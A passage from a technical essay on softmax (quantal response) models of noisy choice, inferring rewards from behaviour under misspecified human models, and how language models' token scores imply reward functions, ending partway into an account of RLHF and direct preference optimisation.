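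The two theories make different predictions for a simple game. Row picks Up or Down while Column picks Left or Right. Row wins if the result is Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column wins otherwise. Every win pays 10 cents, except that Row earns X for Up and Left.

In the Nash equilibrium, Row has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column's payoffs don't depend on X, so Row picks Up half the time however large X is. Only Column responds to X, by picking Left less often as X rises.

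A softmax player does respond to their own payoffs. Suppose X is 90 cents and α is 5 cents. If Column picks Left 19 per cent of the time, Up is worth about 17 cents to Row and Down about 8, so Row picks Up 86 per cent of the time. Column would then do best to pick Right every time, but a softmax Column picks Left 19 per cent of the time. This is the rate we assumed for Column, so these probabilities are an equilibrium.

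McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, ran this game with students. The last row of the table averages the results of six sessions at 90 cents and two at 40 cents, each with 12 players:

| | Up, X = 90 | Left, X = 90 | Up, X = 40 | Left, X = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Softmax, α = 5 cents | 86% | 19% | 72% | 29% |
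| Softmax with risk aversion | 61% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| Observed | 64% | 23% | 55% | 33% |

Row players chose Up more often when it paid more, as the softmax predicts but Nash equilibrium does not. The effect was much smaller than the plain softmax predicts, though. At X = 90, Column players' choices imply a temperature of about 2 cents and Row players' choices imply about 22 cents, so no single temperature fits both.

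The effect can be larger when people play only once. Goeree and Holt (1999), in *Stochastic game theory*, argued that relaxing perfect rationality greatly improves explanations of how people play, including their first decisions. In a 2001 experiment with a similar game, they raised one of Row's payoffs from 80 to 320 cents. The share of Row players who chose the favoured action rose from 48 to 96 per cent, although the Nash prediction was 50 per cent in both cases.

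### Risk aversion

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, suggest that players respond less to large payoffs because they are averse to risk. They define the utility of a payoff x as x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion. At their estimate of r = 0.43, 90 cents has only 3.5 times the utility of 10 cents. The third row of the table uses this estimate and sets α to one-fifth of the utility of 10 cents. Its predictions are within three percentage points of every observed frequency.

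To separate risk aversion from noise, Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which each player had a safe option paying 160 or 200 cents and a risky one paying 10 or 370. Without risk aversion, the column player should take the risky option 53 per cent of the time in the Nash equilibrium, and they prove that softmax noise can never reduce this below 50 per cent. In the experiment, column players took the risky option only 35 per cent of the time, and they chose the safe option more often in all six sessions.

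Risk aversion changes the reward function but not the choice rule, so this evidence doesn't count against the softmax. It shows that an observer who treats money as the reward can misread people's choices. Risk aversion may also explain why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little change when they multiplied Row's payoffs by four. Larger payoffs should make a softmax player more accurate, but at r = 0.43 risk aversion almost exactly offsets this.

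The estimates of r were stable across three sets of experiments, at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43. When the players of the safe-and-risky game also chose between lotteries, their choices gave a somewhat lower estimate of 0.31. The estimated temperatures varied far more, at 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042. Goeree and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures. An observer therefore can't safely apply a temperature estimated in one setting to another.

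### How much can noise explain?

Quantal response equilibrium fits many experiments well, but a model with an adjustable error term fits data more easily. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that a modeller who can freely choose the error distribution can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, in any game. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

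Their proof uses an odd but simple kind of error. Suppose Left is worth 1 less than Right, and someone picks Left 90 per cent of the time. Let the error on Left be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and let Right have no error. The error on Left averages zero, but it makes Left look better than Right 90 per cent of the time.

A softmax player never picks the worse of two options more than half of the time, so the softmax rules out some behaviour. How much it rules out depends on the game. In a symmetric game with two actions each, the modeller has only one probability to explain and can adjust α to fit it. With more actions, the softmax can fit only a narrow set of outcomes.

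Haile and colleagues therefore recommend changing the payoffs while keeping the error distribution fixed. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, players should choose it more often. They point out that many studies instead estimate a new temperature for each version of a game. The few that kept the distribution fixed had mixed results. The model with a fixed distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in one game, the traveller's dilemma, but predicted choices poorly across a range of games. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience.

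The problem is worse for someone who wants to infer rewards than for experimenters, who know the payoffs and can check whether players respond to them. Haile and colleagues conclude that if both the payoffs and the error distribution are unknown, an observer can learn nothing about the payoffs from behaviour in a single game. The observer therefore has to assume something about errors to learn about rewards.

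### Pooling different people

Most experiments estimate one temperature for a whole group, as Russell Golman notes in *Homogeneity Bias*. If people's temperatures differ, the group as a whole doesn't follow a softmax, even if every member does.

A group can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even if every member satisfies it. Suppose options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and half the group has temperature α = 0.5 while the other half has α = 2. The group chooses A 69 per cent of the time, B 21 per cent and C 10 per cent. An observer who assumed a single temperature would conclude that the difference in reward between A and B was about 1.6 times that between B and C, although the two are equal. Removing C also lowers the group's odds of choosing A over B from 3.2 to 3.0, whereas under IIA they would stay the same.

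Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, designed experiments to detect such differences. They found that people's choices were random but responded to payoffs, more strongly for some people than for others. Players also tended to underestimate how strongly others responded. McKelvey and Palfrey's original equilibrium allows for noisy choices but not for such mistaken expectations.

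### Decoys and similar options

Individuals can violate IIA too. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that a decoy can make another option more popular. If a shopper is choosing between a cheap camera and a good one, adding a third that is slightly worse than the good one and costs more can increase sales of the good one. This contradicts the softmax and every other model where people add random shocks to fixed values, because adding an option in these models can't make an existing one more popular. However, later experiments often failed to find the effect when people saw pictures of the options or tried them, instead of reading a list of numbers. The decoy effect may therefore matter less in everyday choices than in questionnaires.

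Similar options cause a different problem, which is especially serious when people choose among whole trajectories. A person can reach around an obstacle in countless slightly different ways, and a softmax treats each as a separate option, like the red and blue buses. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar ones are available.

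Suppose a person reaching around a vase can take one path on the left or any of ten nearly identical paths on the right, all equally good. As with the ten paraphrases earlier, the softmax gives the left path a probability of only 9 per cent. The corrected rule gives the ten paths on the right the combined weight of a single path, so the probability of going left rises to one half.

Unlike nested logit, this rule needs only a measure of similarity between trajectories, so two paths can be partly alike. The choice of measure matters. Two paths might be close together in space but differ in whether a full cup passes over a laptop, and someone who cares about the laptop wouldn't treat them as duplicates. Bobu and colleagues tested the method on learning from people's demonstrations with a seven-joint robot arm.

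### Errors that repeat

In the softmax model, each choice has a new random error, but people often repeat the same mistake. The persistent shocks that Rust found for some buses may be an example.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) apply the exponential rule to policies instead of actions or trajectories. Policies that earn more reward are more probable. They assume each person keeps one policy, so an observer can learn a person's habits while watching them act.

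Suppose someone walks through one of two doors on each of four trips, and the left door costs 0.25α more per trip. To keep the sums simple, suppose there are only three possible policies:

| Policy | Expected total cost | Probability beforehand | Probability after two trips through the left door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 51% | 0% |
| Random, half and half | 0.5α | 31% | 29% |
| Always left | α | 19% | 71% |

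After seeing the person go through the left door twice, the observer expects them to use it again with probability 85 per cent. An ordinary softmax would give 44 per cent, regardless of how many times the person had already gone left.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and each has to adapt to the other's habits. They report that it predicts people's behaviour, and helps an artificial partner work with them, just as well as models that imitate recorded human play, while using far less data. The method still assumes that habits that lose more reward are rarer. If many people share a misconception that loses a lot of reward, the method will at first assign it a low probability and will need more evidence to recognise it.

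*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change, letting the temperature differ between states. The model can then describe someone who chooses carefully in familiar situations and carelessly in others. Varying the temperature also makes rewards harder to compare, because an observer who doesn't know how it varies can't tell which choice mattered more to the person.

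### Inferring rewards with the wrong model

Some human errors have a consistent direction. People may undervalue distant rewards or think they have more control over events than they do. An observer who assumes that errors are random will attribute these consistent errors to the person's preferences.

For example, suppose someone with α = 1 can take a reward of 1 now or wait three steps for a reward of 6. If their discount factor is 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.75 to them now, so they take the early one 56 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will calculate the later reward as 0.75/0.9³, or about 1.03. The observer concludes that, delay aside, the person values the two rewards almost equally, when they value the later one six times as much.

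*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used randomly generated decision problems and a driving task to compare observers who knew a simulated person's bias with observers who always assumed softmax choice. Wrongly assuming softmax harmed the inferred rewards far more than any difference between biases did. When the observer knew the bias, some biases even made rewards easier to infer than they would be from a more rational person, because mistakes can carry information about the rewards.

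### When small errors stay small

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how accurate a model must be to infer rewards well. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure a model's error by the KL divergence from the person's true choice probabilities to the predicted ones. They prove that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

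In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person follows the softmax, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely as the softmax predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. If that interval were a trillionth wide, they would still pick from it only about once in a thousand choices, so the softmax would describe them well.

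Now suppose the interval surrounds 0.9 and the observer sees the person pick 0.9. An observer who assumes the softmax would infer that θ is close to 1, because high numbers seem better. Someone who knew about the exception would conclude that θ is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues consider this kind of case unlikely in practice, since the person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

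They also prove an upper limit on the error when the log-probability of every choice, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. This condition rules out the sudden jump in the example. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the divergence, averaged over the states the person visits, so a better model of the person lowers this limit.

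The guarantee can be weak because c is small when choices are nearly certain. For a softmax choice between two options at α = 1, the curvature equals the product of the two probabilities. If the options are equally good, the curvature is 0.25 and the multiplier 2/c is 8. If the reward gap could be as large as 5, the curvature could be as low as 0.0066, which raises the multiplier to about 300.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by particular biases, but these bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an assumed discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.8, the bound is 40. In the delayed-reward example, where the observer's model was badly wrong, the divergence was only about 1.2.

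Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds, a simulated person had to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava, and could settle for a smaller reward on the way. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The simulated person had either too low a discount factor or too much confidence that moves would work. In both cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

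They then collected trajectories from 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and tried to infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour. They started with a nearly optimal model of the player and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. The estimate improved as the model became more accurate.

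This is useful evidence, but the test was fairly easy. The demonstrator was a policy trained on the combined data, not an individual person, and the observer had only one unknown number to infer. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, but usually many different rewards give every choice the same probability. The curvature c is zero in the directions that connect these rewards, so the guarantee no longer applies.

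In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate allow for this ambiguity and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They show that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead an observer to infer a reward that ranks policies incorrectly.

The two-state agent from the earlier section shows why. It stays where it is 80 per cent of the time and has α = 1 and γ = 0.9. If an observer knows γ, always staying is optimal under every reward that fits the agent's behaviour. If the observer instead assumes γ = 0.8, setting v(A) = 2 and v(B) = 0 gives a reward that also fits the behaviour perfectly. But a robot that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor of 0.9 will leave B for A, because the reward includes a spurious bonus of 0.2 for each move that ends in A. If the robot moves to A and stays there forever,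 these bonuses are worth 2 after discounting, which is more than the 1.39 it loses by switching.

Assuming γ = 0.89 instead doesn't remove the problem, because a reward with v(A) = 20 also fits the behaviour and leads to the same mistake. An observer could exclude such large values of v by assumption, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues do when they leave only one number unknown. The mistake also disappears if the robot plans with the observer's wrong discount factor in the same environment, since the two errors then cancel.

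## In what sense does a language model contain a reward function?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and anyone who can run the model can look up the exact probability of every possible next token. An observer of people, by contrast, has to estimate their choice probabilities from a limited record and guess their discount factor and temperature. The inverse formulas from earlier sections turn the model's probabilities into a reward function for text, but it is harder to say what this reward function measures.

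### Writing as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the state, so the transitions are deterministic. Generation stops when the model picks a special end token, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

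The text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to each state. The states therefore form a tree, like the two-step tree from an earlier section but with tens of thousands of branches at each step.

In each state, the model gives every token a score called a *logit*. The softmax of these scores, normally at α = 1, gives the probabilities of the next token. The model is called *autoregressive* because each token depends on the ones before it.

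An *energy-based model* gives a single score R to a complete response and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(R/α). Because R scores the whole response, the effect of the beginning on the score can depend on the end. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that every autoregressive model has an energy-based counterpart that gives each response exactly the same probability, and vice versa.

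### Deriving the scores from the chain rule

The proof starts from the chain rule, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose R is the sum over tokens of a reward r. This assumption doesn't restrict R, because a reward given only for complete responses can be assigned entirely to the end marker, with zero for every other token.

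Take responses of three tokens and set α = 1. The probability of a response is proportional to

exp(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

Once the first two tokens are fixed, r₁ and r₂ are the same whichever token comes last, so they cancel. The probability of the last token is proportional to exp(r₃), and its score is just its reward.

To find the score of the second token, add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with the same two tokens. The sum is proportional to

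exp(r₁ + r₂) × Σ exp(r₃) = exp(r₁ + r₂ + V)

where V is the log-sum-exp of the scores in the state that the second token leads to. The first token is already fixed, so r₁ cancels, and the second token's score is r₂ + V. The same step works for the first token and for responses of any length, which gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state)

for every token except the end marker, whose score is its reward alone. This is the soft Bellman equation with γ = 1 and certain transitions.

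The derivation applies to any distribution that gives every possible response a positive probability, whether or not it comes from an agent that values entropy or plans.

### Why one direction is cheap

To go from scores to rewards, rearrange the formula:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(next state)

In the two-step tree, the first moves have scores of 1.693 and 1.5. Subtracting the soft values of the states they lead to, which are also 1.693 and 1.5, gives the original rewards of zero. To recover the rewards for a real text, we need only the scores at each position and the next, which the model computes anyway. The work is proportional to the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, and a computer can do it for all positions at once.

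Going from rewards to scores takes far more computation than the reverse, because the V of the first state depends on every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues also had to sum over a huge number of routes. This was feasible because many routes pass through the same junction, so the algorithm could compute the junction's value once and reuse it. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never reach the same state. They could if the model used only the previous token, and Blondel and colleagues note that the computation would then be proportional to the length times the square of the vocabulary size.

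Energy-based models have a related disadvantage when they generate text. An autoregressive model needs only one pass, drawing one token after another, whereas an energy-based model usually has to start with some text and revise it many times. In practice, the revision stops before the probability of producing each text exactly matches the probability the model assigns to it.

### Many token rewards, one set of probabilities

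Rafailov and colleagues conclude from the soft Bellman equation that any language model's scores are the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one in this setting, even without discounting. They add that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

Rewards correspond to scores, and the probabilities contain less information than the scores. Adding 10 to every score in one state leaves the softmax unchanged, but it lowers the implied reward of the token that leads to this state by 10 and raises the rewards of the tokens that can follow by 10. Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the reward function. The scores of a finished model do determine one, but a second model with identical behaviour could imply a different one.

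The table shows three reward functions that all give the two-step tree the same probabilities at α = 1. The last column has the smallest possible sum of squared rewards.

| | Original reward | Log-probability | Smallest squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | −0.601 | −0.143 |
| Either ending on the left | 1 | −0.693 | −0.071 |
| Go right | 0 | −0.794 | 0.143 |
| The ending on the right | 1.5 | 0 | 0.143 |
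| Total for a left-hand path | 1 | −1.294 | −0.214 |
| Total for the right-hand path | 1.5 | −0.794 | 0.286 |

The right-hand path earns 0.5 more than a left-hand path in every column, but the columns differ in which first move earns more. Left and Right earn the same under the original reward, Left earns more in the log-probabilities column, and Right earns more in the smallest-squares column.

The same holds for any language model. Along a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the tree, so the total reward is

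α log(probability of the response) + V(prompt)

The probabilities therefore determine the rewards of complete responses to the same prompt, up to one constant, which is enough to rank them. But we can't find the step where a proof goes wrong by looking for a token with a low reward, because a different choice of V could move the low reward to another token. We also can't tell whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another, because each prompt has its own constant.

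The free choice of V was a problem for robots because their environment might change. A language model's environment can't change, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

### A reward for being likely

*Pretraining* adjusts a model to make a large collection of text as probable as possible. Under the formula for the total reward, a response therefore has a high implied reward if it is a likely continuation of the prompt based on that text, whether or not it is true or useful.

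Suppose 60 per cent of the texts answering a question give the same wrong answer and 20 per cent give the right one. A model that fits these texts perfectly gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by α log 3, or about 1.1α. If writers also phrase the right answer in ten equally common ways and the wrong answer in only one, the reward of each correct phrasing falls by another 2.3α.

Longer responses tend to have lower total rewards because each token multiplies the probability of the response by a number below one. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), a paper on training small language models, derives a reward from a model's scores in the same way, then divides it by the number of tokens to get the average log-probability per token.

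Averaging the reward over tokens can reverse a ranking. If every token of a 10-token response has a probability of 0.5, and every token of a 20-token response has a probability of 0.6, the totals at α = 1 are −6.9 and −10.2, which rank the shorter response higher, but the averages are −0.69 and −0.51, which rank the longer one higher. The average may well be a better guide to quality. However, the model's probabilities are the softmax of the total, so the average is not a reward that explains how the model writes.

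### Using the implied reward as a judge

Despite these problems, researchers have tried to extract rewards from language models and use those rewards to judge answers. If this worked, developers could avoid the expense of collecting human judgements and training a separate reward model.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proposal called the *endogenous reward*. Its proponents prove that a model's scores are the optimal Q-function for a form of inverse reinforcement learning, then apply the inverse formula to derive a reward from those scores. They conclude that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model.

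The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. This is a strong assumption for internet text, which includes mistakes, advertising and bad advice. It is more plausible for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model further on example answers they have selected. The survey reports a separate 2025 proof that this stage is equivalent to inverse Q-learning, the approach behind IQ-Learn, so the model learns token rewards that explain the examples, including any flaws in them.

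*LC-ERD* (2026) applies the inverse formula to reasoning. It acknowledges that potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, but claims to remove the ambiguity by choosing the reward with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size. This rule selects a single reward, but not necessarily the original one. If the norm uses the sum of squares, the rule would select the last column of the table above, which penalises going left although the original reward did not. The least-squares method of Belomestny and colleagues has the same limitation.

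Such rewards may also not carry over well to new answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training a model on one answer changes the reward of another. The change includes a coefficient for every pair of tokens, one from each answer, and the coefficient is larger when the two tokens are the same. A paraphrase shares few tokens with the original answer, so its reward may increase much less when the model is trained on the original, even though both mean the same thing.

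Other researchers use separate models to judge and write text. The survey describes Q-RM, a judging model that learns from people's preferences between answers to output a Q-value for each token. Training it requires the human data that an extracted reward was supposed to replace, but unlike pretraining data, which show what people write, these data show which answers people prefer.

### A planning task that next-token training fails

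A token's score includes V, which depends on everything that might follow. A model with the right scores therefore looks ahead, even though it produces only one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that training may not find the right scores.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned with models that never learn a good plan. They distinguish this from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87 per cent chance of containing an error. But such a model might still have learned a good plan, and another program could check its work and make it try again.

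Their example is a star-shaped graph with several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the central node and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Working backwards is easy, because only one path leads from the goal to the centre. When the model works forwards, only the first step is hard, because it has to know which arm contains the goal.

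Next-token training normally uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. On this task, the model can therefore find every node after the first by looking for a connection from the previous correct node, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

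Because of the shortcut, the first node is the only token that could teach the model to plan. To predict it, the model has to trace the whole arm internally, and a partly correct method does no better than guessing. Training therefore has little to guide it towards the correct method.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small Transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large from 2019, and Mamba, which uses a different architecture. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did about as well as picking an arm at random, which finds the right path 20 per cent of the time with five arms.

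To check the explanation, the researchers gave the models a random first node. The models followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the models wrote the path from the goal to the centre, even models trained from scratch could solve the task.

They also hid the correct earlier tokens during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. The models usually couldn't fit even the training examples this way, but on some easier graphs it worked. In one of these cases, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it had discovered the backward method.

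Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with stories, where a writer may need to decide on the backstory before writing the opening conflict. Their experiments required the model to answer without showing any working. A model that first wrote the path backwards would turn the hard version of the task into the easy one, so the result does not show that models that reason in writing can't plan.

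### What the ideal minimum includes

Blondel and colleagues reply that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed because the minimum of the training objective is hard to reach, not because the objective is wrong. They prove that if the model can represent any function, the lowest possible average loss is the same for autoregressive and energy-based models, and the soft Bellman equation relates the functions that achieve it. The next-token scores that minimize this loss therefore include the future value V.

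We can see this in the star graph with five arms. A model that guesses the first node and then follows the arm has an average loss of log 5, or 1.61, per path. The ideal model has a loss of zero, so guessing does not minimize the loss.

However, the proof concerns the average loss over all possible examples, and the models in the experiment were trained on only 200,000. They fitted those perfectly, presumably by memorising the first nodes, so their training loss was already close to its minimum. Better optimisation on the same examples would not necessarily have helped. The models needed a solution that also worked on new graphs, and the theorem does not show how to find one.

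The two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that the chain rule lets a next-token model represent any distribution over texts. The rule also works in either direction, so the forward and reversed versions of the task have the same minimum loss, but only one was learnable in their experiments. We therefore can't tell from the location of the minimum whether training will reach it.

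A model that predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response, according to the lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). This is true, but for some tasks predicting the next word perfectly is as hard as planning.

Suppose the prompt is 8,633 and the response has to be its two prime factors. An energy-based model can score the finished response "89 × 97" with a single multiplication. An autoregressive model has to give the digit 8 a high score before it has written anything, so it must already have computed a factor. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the score has to include both the immediate reward and the value of all possible continuations, and that the network has to compute it from only the prompt and the tokens written so far.

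### Tiny models and real ones

Blondel and colleagues tested their results on artificial languages small enough to list every sequence. One had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4 (4,096 sequences), and the other had 4 tokens and sequences of length 8 (65,536 sequences). They trained autoregressive and energy-based Transformers with about 3,600 or about 77,000 parameters.

Both kinds of model had similar losses throughout training and reached the same final loss. Converting the energy-based model's scores with the soft Bellman equation gave results close to the autoregressive model's scores, apart from the arbitrary shift in each state. The exception was when a single sequence had nearly all the probability, where the scores differed even though the probabilities matched. This is the problem of rare actions again, since a large change in the score of a very unlikely token hardly affects its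 probability.

These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they avoid the difficulty that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified. The researchers computed the exact loss over all possible sequences at every step, so the models never had to generalise from a sample to new cases, which is where the models in the star-graph experiment failed.

For larger models with α = 1, Blondel and colleagues prove that if no score differs from its ideal value by more than ε, the KL divergence between the model's distribution over responses and the ideal one is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum response length in tokens. With 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 20. A divergence that large would put the model very far from the ideal distribution, although the actual divergence could be much smaller. They also show that some Transformer can make ε as small as we like, but it may have to be wider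 for larger vocabularies, and they don't show that training would find it.

### Lowering the temperature

The difference between a token's reward and its score matters when users change the temperature. Users often lower it below 1 to make a model's output more predictable. The software then divides each token's score by the new temperature, but the score still includes the value of the future at the old temperature.

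In the two-step tree, Left has a score of 1.693 and Right has a score of 1.5. Halving the temperature token by token doubles the gap between them, so the probability of Left rises from 0.548 to 0.595. But Left's score includes a bonus of log 2 for its two endings. At α = 0.5 this bonus should be half as large, reducing the score to 1.347. Right would then be the better first move, and the probability of Left would fall to 0.424. We get the same answer if we apply the lower temperature to complete paths, by squaring their probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one.

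| Temperature | Left, changing it token by token | Left, changing it for whole paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.424 |
| 0.25 | 0.684 | 0.213 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 |

Near zero, the token-by-token method always picks the most likely next token and gets a path worth 1, while the whole-path method picks the most likely path, which is worth 1.5.

Lowering a model's token temperature therefore changes the reward function implied by its output, as well as making the output less random. An observer who saw only the output at α = 0.5, and assumed the model was soft-optimal at that temperature, would calculate that the right-hand path was worth 0.15 more than either left-hand path, although the original difference was 0.5. At α = 0.25, the observer would conclude that the left-hand paths were slightly better.

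### Entropy calibration

The same distinction matters for the quality of long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model *entropy calibrated* if the entropy of the text it generates equals its average loss on human text. A model with too much entropy tends to become incoherent, and one with too little tends to repeat itself.

They measured this by having four families of models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The entropy per token of the models' own writing increased as the text got longer, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models were not much better at prose. At one typical rate of improvement they found, reducing the error tenfold would require 10¹⁰ times as much data. The improvement was faster for computer programs.

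Lowering the token temperature reduces the entropy but increases the loss on human text, because the model gives too little probability to some of the things people write. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had the same two effects. In theory, applying the temperature to whole texts would fix the entropy without increasing the loss, but it requires a sum over all possible texts. Turning rewards into scores takes so much computation because it requires the same sum.

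Steven Cao and colleagues propose an approximation that corrects each token's score for the entropy of what might follow:

new score = (1 + λ) × log-probability of the token − λ × future entropy

Setting λ = 1 corresponds to halving the temperature. In the tree, the future entropy is log 2 after Left and zero after Right. The corrected scores are −1.896 and −1.589, which give Left a probability of 0.424, the same as the whole-path method gives. The match is exact here because the two endings on the left are equally likely, but in general the correction is approximate.

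This correction can provably make a model almost perfectly calibrated without increasing its loss, provided that another model can predict the future entropy accurately. The procedure is too slow to use in practice because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token, and many generated continuations to train them. A faster version could predict entropy only a few tokens ahead, but its guarantee would be weaker.

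## How is the equivalence used to train language models?

A pretrained model's implied reward is high for likely text, but developers want models to write text that people prefer. The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits a reward function to people's judgements, then trains the model to produce text with high reward while keeping its probabilities close to their starting values. Direct preference optimisation combines these two stages into one by turning the model's probabilities into rewards.

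### Fitting a reward to comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952, converts the comparisons into rewards. It is the softmax for two options at temperature 1. The probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

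σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The *reward model* is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 75 per cent of people prefer the first of two answers, its fitted reward is higher than the second's by log 3, or about 1.10.

We can infer rewards from choices only relative to the temperature, so fixing the temperature at 1 just sets the unit of reward. If people chose more noisily, the fitted differences in reward would be smaller, and the next stage would change the policy less at the same α.

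The model also assumes that one reward function can describe everyone. If three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each comparison.

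A more detailed representation of the answers doesn't necessarily help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) divides a reward model's extra error into a part that comes from treating different answers as alike and a part that comes from disagreements no single reward can express. Under a mild assumption, a more detailed representation reduces the lower bound on the first part but raises the lower bound on the second. For example, the cycle doesn't arise for a model that can't distinguish A, B and C, but such a model can't rank them.

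### Maximising the reward under a penalty

The second stage maximises expected reward minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the fine-tuned model before this stage. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. As in a single choice, the best policy is

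π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α) / Z

with a separate Z for each prompt.

Developers know this formula but can't sample from it directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Generating one token at a time has the same problem, since each token's score includes a soft value that sums over all continuations. Developers could also draw many answers from π₀ and reweight them by exp(r/α), but if the reference model writes a suitable answer once in a million attempts, they would need about a million draws for each prompt.

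They therefore approximate the best policy by training, often with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that restricts the size of each update. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each answer's probability rises or falls according to

r(y) − α log(π(y)/π₀(y))

At the optimum, this adjusted score equals α log Z for every answer, so moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing. In practice, the network can't represent every distribution, and training stops before the scores are equal. Inverting the finished model's probabilities therefore recovers only an approximation of the reward used to train it.

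### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the inverse formula to avoid fitting a separate reward model:

1. Solve the formula for the best policy to get the reward: r(y) = α log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + α log Z.
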